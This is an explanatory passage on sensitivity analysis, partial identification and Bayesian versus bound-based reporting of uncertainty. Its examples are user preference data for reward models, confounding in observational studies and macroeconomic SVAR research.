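With no assumption about $q$, the share lies between 0.24 and 0.94. The developer can't even say whether most users prefer detail.

The developer can narrow the range by assuming a limit on how much the two groups differ. The odds that a prompt writer prefers the detailed answer are 0.8 to 0.2, or 4. Suppose the two groups' odds differ by a factor of at most 2. The others' odds are then between 2 and 8, so $q$ is between 0.67 and 0.89, and the share of all users who prefer detail is between 0.71 and 0.86. The factor of 2 is a sensitivity parameter, a limit the analyst chooses for the strength of an unmeasured confounder.

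The developer can also calculate how large the factor would have to be to overturn the conclusion that a majority of all users prefers detail. That conclusion holds if $q$ is above 0.371, which corresponds to odds of 0.59. Since $4/0.59 \approx 6.8$, the factor would have to reach about 6.8. A reader who disputes the cap of 2 can then judge whether a factor that large is believable.

Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used this kind of reasoning in 1959 to defend the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that a genetic predisposition might cause both. Cornfield's group calculated that the predisposition would have to be nine times as common among smokers as among non-smokers to explain the association on its own (Zhao, Small and Bhattacharya, 2017, *Sensitivity analysis for inverse probability weighting estimators via the percentile bootstrap*).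 Few people thought a gene could have such a strong effect.

### Rosenbaum's cap and Tan's cap

Statisticians usually apply the cap to how people enter the data rather than to their preferences. The two are equivalent in this example because an odds ratio is the same in both directions. If prompt writers have twice the odds of preferring detail, then people who prefer detail have twice the odds of being prompt writers.

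Paul Rosenbaum's sensitivity model, from the 1980s, compares two people who look the same in the recorded data. It assumes that their odds of receiving a treatment (here, of writing the specialised prompt) differ by a factor of at most $\Gamma$, whatever their hidden traits. Zhiqiang Tan's marginal sensitivity model, from 2006, compares one person with the average. It assumes that a person's odds differ by a factor of at most $\Lambda$ from the overall odds among people with the same recorded traits:

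$$\frac{1}{\Lambda} \le \frac{e(x,u)/(1-e(x,u))}{e(x)/(1-e(x))} \le \Lambda$$

Here $e(x)$ is the chance that someone with recorded traits $x$ writes the prompt, and $e(x,u)$ is the same chance when the hidden trait $u$ is also known.

The same number therefore allows more confounding in Tan's model. If it is 2, one person's odds could be twice the average and another's half the average, so their odds would differ by a factor of 4.

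| Cap | Share who prefer detail, Rosenbaum | Share who prefer detail, Tan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 2 | 0.71 to 0.86 | 0.66 to 0.87 |
| 3 | 0.64 to 0.89 | 0.52 to 0.89 |
| 7 | 0.49 to 0.92 | 0.32 to 0.92 |
| None | 0.24 to 0.94 | 0.24 to 0.94 |

The majority conclusion fails at a factor of 6.8 on Rosenbaum's scale and 3.1 on Tan's, so a breaking point is hard to interpret if the report doesn't name the model.

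Neither model requires the analyst to say what the hidden trait is. Following a suggestion by James Robins, Zhao and colleagues treat the answer itself as the hidden trait (here, whether a person would prefer detail). This works because any trait distorts the result only to the extent that people who would answer differently also write the prompt at different rates.

Suppose that 30% of users are experts, and that 80% of experts but only about 9% of other users write the specialised prompt. Suppose also that 90% of experts and 40% of other users prefer detail. These figures reproduce the data exactly, because 30% of users write the prompt and 80% of those prefer detail. But only 55% of all users prefer detail. Experts' odds of writing the prompt are about 43 times those of other users. The odds of preferring detail are only about 5 times as high among people who write the prompt as among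 those who don't, because some prompt writers aren't experts and some experts don't write the prompt. An analyst who caps this second ratio needs to allow for about 5 rather than 43, and a cap of 2 would exclude the true figure of 55%.

### How to justify a cap

The data don't reveal the factor, so the cap must be justified by other evidence. One option is to ask people who know how the choices were made. In *Off-policy Policy Evaluation For Sequential Decisions Under Unobserved Confounding*, Namkoong, Keramati and colleagues (2020) recommend consulting the doctors whose decisions produced the medical data. The paper also reports the value of $\Gamma$ at which a conclusion fails, which Rosenbaum calls the design sensitivity.

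Another option is to compare the hidden trait with recorded ones. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Learning under Unobserved Confounding*, leave out each recorded trait in turn and see how much the estimated odds of treatment change. If leaving out a user's age, language or country never changes the odds of writing a specialised prompt by more than a factor of 1.5, a cap of 2 allows for a hidden trait somewhat stronger than any of these. *Calibrated sensitivity models* (2024) sets the cap as a multiple of the measured confounding and accounts for the error in measuring it. But developers record the traits that are easy to record, and in the example, expertise matters far more than a typical demographic trait, so a cap based on age and country would probably be too low.

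A randomised experiment gives firmer support. In a study of job training, officials randomly decided who was eligible, although some eligible people never took part. Jin and colleagues derived bounds from this random assignment, then chose the smallest $\Lambda$ for which the sensitivity model's lower bound did not exceed the experimental one.

Researchers disagree about whether a cap needs a real-world meaning. Jun and Zincenko (2026), in *Sensitivity Analysis for the Average Treatment Effect under Discrete Unobserved Confounders*, report that some econometricians think it doesn't, since the point is only that the baseline assumption may be false for some reason. Jun and Zincenko reply that nobody can judge how plausible a departure is without knowing what it represents. Their objection applies to preference data, where a developer can discuss with colleagues whether experts are five times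 as likely to want detail, but has little basis for discussing a $\Lambda$ of 3 without such an interpretation.

### A prior on the hidden trait

A Bayesian adds the hidden trait to the model and puts a prior on the strength of its effect. In the example, that strength can be the factor by which prompt writers' odds of preferring detail exceed other users' odds. This is a conditional prior, so more data of the same kind never change it.

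| Prior on the factor | 95% interval for the share who prefer detail | Probability that most users prefer detail |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 1 | 0.80 | 1 |
| Centred on 1, with 95% between 1/2 and 2 | 0.71 to 0.86 | More than 0.9999 |
| Centred on 1, with 95% between 1/7 and 7 | 0.49 to 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Centred on 3, with 95% between 3/4 and 12 | 0.42 to 0.83 | 0.88 |

(The priors are normal on the logarithm of the factor.)

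Training a reward model without the trait amounts to making the assumption in the top row, that the trait's effect is certain to be zero. Few developers would defend that assumption about expertise.

The second row gives the same interval as Rosenbaum's cap of 2, but the Bayesian interval leaves a 5% chance that the factor lies outside the range. A prior can also express knowledge that a symmetric cap ignores. The last row reflects the belief that people who ask specialised questions probably like detail more than others do, which moves the whole interval down. In the example where 55% of users prefer detail, this interval contains the true share and the second row's does not. An analyst who prefers bounds could use the same knowledge by assuming that other users like detail no more than the prompt writers do. The range without a cap would then be 0.24 to 0.80.

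Further assumptions can make the data informative about the hidden trait. Jun and Zincenko assume that the population contains a limited number of hidden types, and that outcomes within each type follow a normal distribution. The shape of the distribution of observed outcomes then reveals something about the types. In a well-known dataset on job training, a standard regression put the average effect at about 0.07. Allowing for a hidden trait, Jun and Zincenko found that the data were consistent with two, three or four types. With two, the effect could be 0.28 or 0.56. With three or more, the identified set was as wide as their version of Manski's bounds. This approach needs outcomes whose distribution has an informative shape, such as ratings on a long scale. It doesn't work for a single choice between two answers, because any mixture of types produces just one percentage.

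Some researchers now train large models on many simulated datasets to estimate causal effects in new ones. The simulations act as a prior because they determine which hidden causes the model treats as likely. Jung, Seo and colleagues (2026) tested such models in *What You Observe Determines How You Identify Causal Effects* by fixing the true effects and varying which variables each method could see. When those variables could only narrow an effect to a range (partial identification), methods that combined a general-purpose predictor with explicit formulas for the bounds located the ends of the range most accurately. That comparison favours methods built to find bounds, because most of the pre-trained models give a point estimate or a posterior instead.

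### Confounders nobody thought of

In 1990, a reviewer of the observational evidence concluded that it strongly supported the view that dietary carotenoids reduce the risk of lung cancer. Four years later, a large randomised trial found that lung cancer was 18% more common among men who took beta carotene, a carotenoid. Zhao and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the earlier studies had not fully controlled for confounding, since people who take vitamin supplements tend to be healthier and better off to begin with.

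The same can happen to a developer who knows about expertise and records it. In the example, adjusting for expertise gives an estimate that 55% of users prefer detail, which is correct if no other trait matters. But suppose the non-experts who write specialised prompts are mostly caring for a sick relative, and 40% of this group prefer detail, compared with 20% of other non-experts. The recorded data would be the same, but only 42% of all users would prefer detail. A Bayesian who modelled expertise perfectly but left out caring would grow more certain of 55% as data accumulated, and would wrongly conclude that most users prefer detail.

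The range of 24% to 94% includes the true 42%. It would include the true value whatever the neglected trait was, because it allows the other 70% of users to have any preferences, which is also why it is so wide. Recording expertise does not narrow the range, since it provides no choices from people who never judged the comparison.

Recording the trait improves capped bounds, but they can still fail. With a cap of 2 within each group, on Rosenbaum's scale, the range becomes 0.45 to 0.66. This doesn't overlap with the earlier range of 0.71 to 0.86, so a cap of 2 can't have been right both before and after the developer accounted for expertise. The new range also narrowly misses the true value of 0.42, because the odds of preferring detail differ by a factor of about 2.7 between carers and other non-experts.

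A Bayesian can allow for unknown traits by putting the prior on the total difference between people who judged the comparison and people who didn't, as in the table above. As with a cap, the analyst then doesn't have to list the traits, but the prior has to give enough probability to large differences. In the carers' example, the overall factor is about 11. A factor at least that large has a 3% to 4% chance under the last prior in the table, but is practically impossible under the second.

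### Errors that everyone shares

None of these bounds accounts for an error that all annotators make. The range of 0.24 to 0.94 allows for any preference among people who didn't judge the comparison, but is calculated as if those who did made no errors. If everyone tends to choose the more flattering of two answers, even when it serves them less well, the developer could survey every user and get a single exact number, but it would measure how much people like flattery.

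The analyst can allow for such an error only by thinking of it and assuming a limit on its size. Suppose a liking for impressive jargon may have shifted the prompt writers' choices by up to 15 percentage points in either direction. The share of these writers better served by detail is then between 65% and 95%, and the range for all users widens from 0.24–0.94 to about 0.20–0.99. With no limit on the error, the range is 0 to 1. A Bayesian would also have to think of the error and put a prior on its size.

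*From Observation to Intervention* proves that some biases can't be detected from behaviour alone. Suppose a person repeatedly chooses between two options that succeed 20% and 60% of the time, but mistakes half the failures for successes. To them, the options appear to succeed 60% and 80% of the time. An unbiased person with the same initial beliefs and the same way of choosing would behave identically if those were the true rates. Watching the person's choices therefore can't change the odds between the two explanations.

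Experiments can reveal some biases of this kind. The proposed test makes an option fail many times in a row. An unbiased person will give up on it, while someone with strong confirmation bias will keep choosing it because they explain away failures of an option they already trust. But the test can't detect the bias of a person who overlooks some successes and always recognises failures, because this person sees the forced failures just as an unbiased person would.

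Some evidence suggests that errors in preference data have a consistent direction. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, examined two RLHF datasets for annotators who gave inconsistent answers. When they removed the most inconsistent ones, the majority's judgement of whether a response was harmful reversed for 18.6% of prompts, and average ratings shifted by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. If the inconsistency were pure noise, removing these annotators should not have moved the averages in a particular direction. However, inconsistent annotators might also hold different values, in which case removing them introduces a new confounder.

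Working conditions could affect a whole pool of annotators at once. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) argues that paid annotators' working conditions may systematically change which answers they reward, though it describes this as plausible and testable rather than established. If a company gives all its annotators the same long shifts, no one can learn the effect of shift length from its data, because there are no shorter shifts to compare. Varying shift length at random would allow that comparison.

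### Long conversations

Confounding can accumulate when a hidden trait affects many decisions in a row. Suppose users choose between a long and a short reply at each turn of a conversation and rate their satisfaction at the end. Half of them are cheerful and always satisfied, and the other half are gloomy and never satisfied, whatever the replies. Cheerful users pick the long reply 59% of the time and gloomy users 41% of the time, so the odds of picking it are about twice as high for cheerful users.

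After one turn, 59% of those who chose the long reply are satisfied. After ten turns, cheerful users are $2^{10/2} = 32$ times as likely as gloomy ones to have chosen the long reply every time, so 97% of those who did are satisfied. A chatbot that always gave long replies would satisfy half of users, as would one that always gave short replies, but an analyst would conclude from these data that the first would satisfy almost everyone and the second almost no one. Namkoong and colleagues use an example with this structure to show that the bias from ignoring a confounder can grow exponentially with the number of decisions. Worst-case bounds have to allow for this bias, so they soon become too wide to be useful as decisions are added.

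The bounds stay informative if the hidden trait affects only one decision. Namkoong and colleagues simulated the treatment of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and assumed that unrecorded illnesses affected only the initial decision to give antibiotics. Their bounds supported starting with antibiotics up to a $\Gamma$ of 5.6. A cruder calculation from the same data and assumptions stopped supporting this conclusion at 1.75, so a reported range may be wide partly because of how it was calculated.

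Researchers have also obtained useful bounds by assuming that the hidden influence is drawn afresh in each period. *Confounding-Robust Policy Evaluation in Infinite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2020) derives the narrowest possible bounds for processes that continue forever, and *Model-Free and Model-Based Policy Evaluation when Causality is Uncertain* (Bruns-Smith, 2022) does related work for processes that end. If users' moods were redrawn at every turn and each turn's satisfaction depended only on the current mood, the analyst's error would stay at 9 points per turn instead of accumulating. The assumption is reasonable for passing distractions but not for expertise, which lasts for the whole conversation.

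### Assigning prompts at random

Developers can remove this kind of confounding by deciding at random who judges which prompts. In the original example, they would show the specialised prompt and its two answers to a random sample of all users. Suppose 90% of them respond, and 56% of those prefer the detailed answer. Whatever the remaining 10% prefer, the share of all users who prefer detail is between 0.50 and 0.60. This narrow range requires no cap or prior on the hidden trait.

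The sample also provides evidence about the cap. If between 50.4% and 60.4% of all users prefer detail, the odds of preferring it must be between 3.7 and 6.6 times as high among prompt writers as among other users. The developer could use this range to set a cap or a prior for similar prompts that only their writers have judged. That assumes the confounding is about equally strong for those prompts, which the developer could check by randomising a few of them.

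Partial randomisation can bring much of the benefit of full randomisation. In Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's experiment, assigning a fifth of the prompts at random would have lowered the share of matched examples from 100% to 90%. With that change, the adversarial model's accuracy on mismatched tests rose from 53.5% to 58.9%, more than half of the improvement from full randomisation. Full randomisation also lowered the model's accuracy on matched tests by about two points, because fewer training examples were matched.

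People may skip prompts they're given, especially ones they don't understand. Assigning prompts at random is still useful, because the assignment influences what people judge without changing what they like. Econometricians call such a variable an instrument. *Partial Identification Learning with Categorical Treatments for Individualized Treatment Rules* (Hruza, Morzywołek and colleagues, 2025) uses instruments to narrow bounds on the effects of several treatments. In simulations with hidden confounders, treatment rules learned from these bounds came closer to the best possible rule than existing alternatives did.

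Randomisation can replace confounding with an error that many annotators share, because non-experts who have to compare specialist answers may choose the one that sounds more confident. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar suggest asking people to explain their choices, and generating pairs of answers that differ in only one feature, such as length. If non-experts choose the detailed answer because it "sounds more professional", a developer can learn this from their explanations but not from any number of randomly assigned choices.

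## Which kind of report is more honest?

Even the best comparisons a developer can collect usually leave some values undetermined, and someone has to explain this to the people who will use the results. Defenders of bounds and defenders of priors both call their kind of report the honest one, but they often mean different things by "honest".

### What honesty can mean

An honest report might be one that shows which conclusions come from the data and which from assumptions. It might be one that contains the truth as often as it claims to, or one that states everything the analyst believes. These standards can conflict. In the survey of users, 80% answer and 60% of those prefer A, while the share $q$ of silent users who prefer A is unknown. With unlimited users, three analysts could report the following:

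| Report on the share who prefer A | Separates data from assumptions? | Contains the truth as often as claimed? | States all the analyst believes? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "60%" | No | Only if silent users agree with respondents | Only if the analyst is sure that they do |
| "Between 48% and 68%" | Yes | Yes, whatever silent users think | Not if the analyst knows anything about silent users |
| "Probably between 48.5% and 67.5%, with a mean of 58%" | Only if the analyst also publishes the prior and the survey results | On average over the prior | Yes, if the prior is a real belief |

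No single standard of honesty is enough. An analyst who always reported "between 0% and 100%" would never be wrong but would tell readers nothing. An analyst could also state in full a sincere belief that all silent users prefer B, and still mislead readers because there was no good reason for the belief.

Requiring analysts to state everything they believe can count against priors as well as for them. An analyst with no view about $q$ still has to pick a distribution, and the two flat priors for this survey put the chance that most users prefer A at 90% and 99%. Either figure is more precise than what the analyst believed.

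### The case against incredible certitude

Manski regards openness about uncertainty as part of the scientific code of conduct. He uses the term "incredible certitude" for exact conclusions that rest on stronger assumptions than the researcher can defend. *The Lure of Incredible Certitude* (Manski, 2018) gives the example of the Congressional Budget Office, which estimates what proposed laws will cost the US government. In 2010 the office predicted that the health insurance law known as Obamacare would reduce federal deficits by $138 billion over ten years. In 2017 it predicted that a bill to repeal part of that law would reduce deficits by $337 billion. It said the second estimate was uncertain but gave no range. The economist Alan Auerbach had written in 1996 that for many similar estimates of tax changes, an honest analyst could report half or twice the figure.

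Ordinary statistical practice does not prevent this. Manski (2026), in *Acceptance speech*, points out that researchers measure and report statistical imprecision, which disappears in large samples. If a survey of 100,000 users drops the fifth who never answered, it gives a 95% interval of 0.597 to 0.603, and readers can't tell from that interval that any users are missing.

Manski uses the term "dueling certitudes" for studies that make incompatible assumptions and each report an exact answer. For example, two models of the same car insurance choices gave average risk premiums of about $116 and $214. He also warns against "wishful extrapolation". A developer would be doing this if they trained a reward model only on requests for help and then trusted its scores for provocative prompts.

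Researchers who report single numbers often say that their audience demands them. The econometrician Jerry Hausman told Manski at a conference in 1988 that a client needs a point estimate and can't be given a bound. Manski considers several defences of this view. One is that the public can't cope with uncertainty, but he finds the evidence weak, since people differ greatly in how they handle it. Another is that a single number makes decisions easier, which is true, but the decisions may be worse if the number is wrong. He accepts that false certainty may be useful in a few limited settings, such as when everyone needs to work from the same figure.

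Hausman's point partly applies to reward learning, because standard training needs one number for each response. But the developer can report more than the number the software uses. A manager who sees only "60%" has no reason to pay for a follow-up of the silent users, but the range "48% to 68%" would show what a follow-up might achieve.

Researchers can also avoid uncertainty by changing the question. The statement that 60% of respondents prefer A is exact and true, but the developer wanted to know about all users. Manski calls this sacrificing relevance for certitude, and accuses economists of doing it when they estimate a policy's effect only on the group for which the data identify it. Similarly, developers in reward learning often report how accurately a reward model predicts comparisons that they held back from training. If those comparisons are like the training data, observationally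 equivalent reward functions all get the same score, so even a perfect score can't show that the developer has found the right one.

Averaging several models can also create false certainty. Climate scientists run dozens of models and usually combine their outputs into one forecast, partly because averaged forecasts have matched past climate better than the individual models do on average. Manski notes that, for squared error, this result follows from algebra and so may reveal nothing about the climate. Suppose two reward models assign accuracy values of 2 and 8, and the true value is 10. Their squared errors are 64 and 4, which average 34. The averaged value of 5 has a squared error of 25. That is lower than 34, but the second model alone is much closer, and the true value is higher than both estimates. Manski and his colleagues recommend keeping the forecasts of all credible models when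 choosing climate policy.

Some people who work with priors also agree with this diagnosis. In *Review Essay on Charles F. Manski's Public Policy in an Uncertain World* (2014), Geweke, a prominent Bayesian econometrician, accepts that policy analysis is full of unwarranted certitude. A Bayesian can object to the figure of 60% as strongly as Manski does and still disagree with him about what should replace it.

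### Occam's razor

Scientists who choose one hypothesis from many that fit the evidence often appeal to Occam's razor, which favors the simplest explanation. In the 2026 version of his argument, Manski objects that nobody has defined simplicity well enough for this purpose. He also knows of no serious reason to believe that simpler hypotheses are more likely to be true. He quotes Milton Friedman, who wrote in 1953 that the choice between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well must be partly arbitrary, with simplicity as one guide. Friedman didn't explain why scientists have to choose at all, when they could report what each hypothesis predicts.

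It can be unclear which explanation is simplest. Suppose comparisons establish only that the values of accuracy and friendliness sum to 10. One analyst might say the simplest explanation is that only one quality matters, so accuracy is worth 10 and friendliness 0. Another might say the simplest explanation values both equally, at 5 each. The first analyst would also need a reason to choose accuracy over friendliness, since the reverse is just as simple.

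AI researchers have been especially fond of the principle. Manski cites a 2024 textbook by Hutter and colleagues that calls it science's most important philosophical tool. He accepts that simplicity can be clear and useful when it refers to how much computation an algorithm needs. He also quotes a recent defence by Sterkenburg, based on statistical learning theory, that does not assume the truth is simple. Such arguments usually concern prediction from limited data, where a complicated model may fit chance features of the sample and then predict new cases badly. They don't help us choose between observationally equivalent hypotheses, which predict new data of the same kind equally well.

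A Bayesian can use a prior to favour simpler hypotheses, as researchers have done for the planners that turn values into behaviour, and still give the other hypotheses some probability. Manski raises a harder question, which applies whether simplicity is used to set a prior or to choose a single hypothesis. People want to know about values so they can act on them, and he has found no philosopher who shows that picking the simplest hypothesis leads to good decisions.

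### Objections to bounds

The oldest complaint is that bounds are too wide. In 1954 the statisticians William Cochran, Frederick Mosteller and John Tukey reviewed Alfred Kinsey's report on male sexual behaviour. They suggested analysing surveys with missing answers cautiously, by calculating how large the error could be if nothing were known about why people had not answered. By 1977 Cochran had lost enthusiasm for the idea because the resulting bounds were too wide to be useful.

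Manski replies that a wide range shows how little the data and credible assumptions establish, and that researchers should face this. He is right about honesty, since a range of 0.48 to 0.68 is just as accurate even if someone hoped for a narrower one. But Cochran was complaining about usefulness, which depends on the question. Although the survey can't determine the share precisely, it does show that the share is above 45%, which may be all a developer needs.

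Another objection is that bounds throw away knowledge. Manski quotes the philosopher Kyle Stanford, who reports that most thinkers see no reason to believe as little as possible when the evidence entitles them to believe more. Suppose the developer followed up the silent users in twenty earlier surveys and found that in nineteen of them, between 40% and 60% preferred A. An analyst who knows this and reports only 0.48 to 0.68 leaves out something the reader would want to know.

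Manski answers that a researcher can state several assumptions of varying credibility and show what follows from each. The analyst can report that the share is between 0.48 and 0.68 with no assumption about silent users, and between 0.56 and 0.60 if they resemble those in the nineteen surveys. Readers can then use the narrowest range whose assumptions they believe.

This answer leads to the objection that Bayesians find most persuasive: a bound can only allow a possibility or exclude it, so it can't reflect evidence that the possibility is unlikely. In the twentieth survey, only 5% of the silent users preferred A. If the analyst's assumption allows for a repeat of that survey, the lower bound falls from 0.56 to 0.49 because of one odd result. If the assumption excludes a repeat, the analyst is treating as impossible something that has already happened. A prior can instead give a repeat a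 probability of about 1 in 20.

Defenders of bounds can point out that some endpoints are not assumptions. The range of 0.48 to 0.68 follows from the fact that a share can't be below 0 or above 1. Where an endpoint does rest on judgement, the analyst can move it and report where the conclusion changes, which here happens when $q$ falls to 0.10. The reader must then decide how likely $q$ is to be that low. But many readers will know less about silent users than the analyst does, and some will treat the middle of the range as the best guess. The middle is 0.58, the same estimate a uniform prior gives, so these readers are in effect using a uniform prior that nobody has defended.

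### The case for a prior, and what it can hide

A Bayesian analysis can use weak evidence, and it is also coherent. All its conclusions follow from one set of beliefs, so they can't contradict each other. Leonard Savage argued for this kind of coherence in 1954. He listed rules that sensible choices seem to obey, and proved that anyone who obeys them acts as if they had a probability distribution and were maximising expected utility.

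Manski replies that Savage's distribution is a mathematical summary of someone's choices, with no necessary connection to reality. Coherence also does little to settle disputes. The analyst with the uniform prior puts the chance of a majority for A at 90%, while the one with the Beta(1,19) prior, who expects nearly all silent users to prefer B, puts it at 14%, and both are coherent.

A better argument is that priors make assumptions explicit. An analyst can drop the silent users without noticing that this assumes anything about them, but an analyst who has to write a distribution for $q$ must state an assumption about them.

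Reporting only the posterior hides the assumption again. With unlimited data, the analyst with the Beta(1,19) prior can report a 95% credible interval of 0.480 to 0.509, which is as narrow as the interval from a survey of about 4,500 users in which everyone answered. A reader who sees only the interval can't tell whether the analyst measured the opinions of thousands of people or guessed those of the silent fifth.

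The usual reply is that the analyst can publish the prior and try others. This works well for the survey, where the conditional prior is a single curve that anyone can inspect, but less well in models with many parameters, where even an expert may not see what a prior implies. Trying a few priors may also miss the extremes. The three that analysts used for the survey gave means of 0.49, 0.58 and 0.61, but other priors that fit the data equally well give means anywhere from 0.48 to 0.68.

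Developers of reward models have a further difficulty because their conditional prior is partly a by-product of pretraining and starting weights. They can name the base model and training settings, but readers can't tell from these how much weight the prior puts on friendliness.

### Robust Bayes

Giacomini and Kitagawa (2021), in *Robust Bayesian Inference for Set-Identified Models*, propose choosing a single prior for the quantities that the data identify, written $\lambda$ as before, and updating it in the usual way. For everything else, the analyst uses every conditional prior that puts all its probability on the identified set. Each conditional prior gives a posterior, and the analyst reports how much these posteriors differ.

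The calculation is easier than it sounds. For any value of $\lambda$, let $\ell(\lambda)$ and $u(\lambda)$ be the lowest and highest values in the identified set. The lowest possible posterior mean comes from a conditional prior that is certain of the lowest value, and the highest from one that is certain of the highest value. The range of posterior means therefore runs from

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(\lambda) \mid D] \quad \text{to} \quad \mathbb{E}[u(\lambda) \mid D]$$

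where $D$ is the data. With 1,000 users, of whom 480 choose A, 320 choose B and 200 stay silent, it is about 0.48 to 0.68.

The posterior probability of an event also becomes a range. Its smallest value is the probability that the event contains the entire identified set. If any part of the set lies outside the event, a conditional prior can put all its weight there. In the survey of 1,000 users, the probability that more than 45% of users prefer A is at least 97%, whatever anyone believes about the silent users.

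A robust credible region applies the same idea to intervals. It is a region $C$ to which every posterior gives at least, say, 95% probability:

$$P(\text{identified set} \subseteq C \mid D) \ge 0.95$$

For the 1,000 users, the shortest such interval is about 0.449 to 0.709, which matches the confidence interval for the whole identified set. Giacomini and Kitagawa prove that the two kinds of interval agree in large samples under certain conditions, one of which is that the identified set has no gaps. A single-prior credible interval does not generally agree with that confidence interval, because it tends to leave out part of the set.

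They say that even an analyst with a credible prior can use the robust results to communicate with people who hold different priors. They don't argue that everyone should give up single priors, and they recommend publishing both sets of results so that readers can see how much the prior added. An analyst who does this can meet both standards in one report, stating their beliefs and separating them from the data.

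### Measuring what the prior adds

Giacomini and Kitagawa put a number on the prior's contribution:

$$\text{prior informativeness} = 1 - \frac{\text{width of the single-prior credible interval}}{\text{width of the robust credible region}}$$

A value near 0 means choosing one conditional prior barely narrowed the interval, and a value near 1 means almost all the apparent precision came from that choice.

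With unlimited users, the robust region in the survey is the identified set, which is 0.20 wide. These are the results when the analyst uses the shortest 95% credible interval:

| Conditional prior | Width of credible interval | Prior informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform on $q$ | 0.190 | 0.05 |
| Uniform on $q^2$ | 0.155 | 0.22 |
| Beta(1,19) on $q$ | 0.029 | 0.85 |
| Certain that $q = 0.60$ | 0 | 1 |

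For the Beta prior, the interval runs from $q = 0$ to $q = 1 - 0.05^{1/19} \approx 0.146$. It covers 14.6% of the possible range, so the informativeness is about 0.85. (An interval that leaves out 2.5% at each end would give 0.82.) The assumption behind the report of "60%", in the last row, gets the highest possible score.

The score depends on the chosen level, so the uniform prior scores 0.05 at 95% but 0.50 at 50%. It also depends on sample size. With 1,000 users, the uniform prior scores about 0.2, because the robust region has to allow for sampling error at both ends of the identified set. Finally, the score is based only on width. If an analyst were sure that the silent users all agreed, but thought they were equally likely to prefer A or B, the 95% interval would cover the whole identified set. The score would then be zero, even though the analyst had ruled out nearly everything between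 the set's two ends.

In reward learning, the measure often fails because the identified set is unbounded. If comparisons fix only the sum of two weights and either can be negative, the robust region for the weight on accuracy is the entire number line. Two Bayesian reward models whose priors have standard deviations of 1 and 10 would both score 1, although the second model's interval is ten times as wide. The score correctly shows that the prior supplied all the limits, but it doesn't help in choosing between the two models.

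### Apparent precision in macroeconomics

Economists have mostly used these methods to study how interest rates and other shocks affect whole economies. They face the same problem as Koopmans did with supply and demand. They can observe how interest rates, prices and output move together, but many combinations of unseen shocks could have produced those movements. They narrow the identified set by assuming, for example, that a surprise rise in interest rates doesn't increase inflation. Most then put a uniform prior on the remaining ways of dividing the movements among the shocks. Giacomini and Kitagawa cite a 2015 warning by Baumeister and Hamilton that this apparently neutral prior can make results look more informative than they are.

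Giacomini and Kitagawa tested this with US data from 1965 to 2006. They estimated by what percentage a typical surprise rise in interest rates changes output, under several sets of assumptions. The table gives two of their results for output two and a half years after the rise. In both models, they assumed that inflation and the real money supply don't rise at first and that interest rates don't fall back below their original path.

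| | Those assumptions only | Also no immediate and no long-run effect on output |
|---|---|---|
| 90% credible interval, uniform prior | −0.43 to 0.14 | −0.40 to −0.01 |
| Range of posterior means, all conditional priors | −0.42 to 0.25 | −0.29 to −0.08 |
| 90% robust credible region | −0.62 to 0.47 | −0.50 to 0.13 |
| Prior informativeness | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Smallest probability that output falls | 1% | 75% |

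In the right-hand column, a researcher with the uniform prior would report a 90% interval that excludes zero and might conclude that output falls. The robust region includes zero, so that conclusion depends on the prior. The data and assumptions are still informative, because under every conditional prior the mean is negative and the probability of a fall is at least 75%. In the left-hand column, the data and assumptions show almost nothing about the direction of the effect. Across all the models and the three reported horizons, prior informativeness ranged from 0.11 to 0.52.

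Giacomini, Kitagawa and Read (2021), in *Identification and Inference Under Narrative Restrictions*, found a similar pattern when they used a historical event to identify the effect. In October 1979 the Federal Reserve raised interest rates sharply under its new chairman, Paul Volcker. When they assumed that this was a surprise tightening and the main cause of that month's change in rates, the ordinary 68% intervals for output excluded zero beyond about a year, but the robust intervals included zero at every horizon. When they added assumptions about several other episodes, output fell with high probability under every conditional prior.

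Two reasonable priors can also give quite different answers. Gafarov, Meier and Montiel Olea (2025), in *Projection Inference for Set-Identified SVARs*, studied how US employment responds to a rise in the demand for labour. Employment five years later could be up to 4% higher under one published prior, but at most 2% higher under another. Their method, which needs no prior, put the upper limit at about 2.5%. The 4% figure exceeds this limit, presumably because that prior also affected quantities that the data identify.

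The conditional prior matters much less when the assumptions allow only a narrow range of answers. In *Fast Posterior Sampling in Tightly Identified SVARs Using 'Soft' Sign Restrictions*, Read and Zhu (2026) examined a model of the oil market with many restrictions. Prior informativeness averaged below 0.3 for almost all the responses they studied, and the main conclusions hardly depended on the conditional prior. They searched each identified set with many random draws, because too few can miss the extremes and make the prior look harmless. The conclusions still depend on the restrictions, and a developer who assumes the wrong choice rule could likewise get an answer that is narrow and robust to the conditional prior but false.

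### Criticism of robust Bayes

Allowing every conditional prior means allowing absurd ones. In the survey, the lowest posterior mean, 0.48, comes from a prior under which it is certain that no silent user prefers A. Giacomini, Kitagawa and Uhlig (2019) themselves make this criticism, noting that the set of priors is huge and may include some that give an extreme scenario a probability of one. The resulting report can be very unhelpful. With unlimited data, it would say only that the probability that most users prefer A is between 0% and 100%. A Bayesian who knows about the twenty earlier surveys could fairly say that robust Bayes discards that knowledge, just as bounds do.

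The range of posterior means can also include values that nobody thinks possible. Suppose Alice's choices at poker show that she values winning at either 10 or −10, depending on whether she wants money or wants to flatter Bob. A conditional prior can assign any probabilities to these two values, so the posterior means run from −10 to 10 and include zero, even though she certainly cares whether she wins. Bacchiocchi and Kitagawa (2024), in *SVARs with breaks*, study economic models whose identified sets may consist of a few separate points. They propose finding all the points and using them in the analysis, which gives a reader more information than the range between them.

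The method also depends on knowing what the data identify. Giacomini and Kitagawa keep a single prior for $\lambda$ because its influence disappears as data accumulate. Most preference datasets have only a few labels for each pair of responses, so this prior may still matter a lot. To separate the two parts of the prior in a large reward model, someone would also have to work out which of the model's judgements could be corrected with more labels and which could not.

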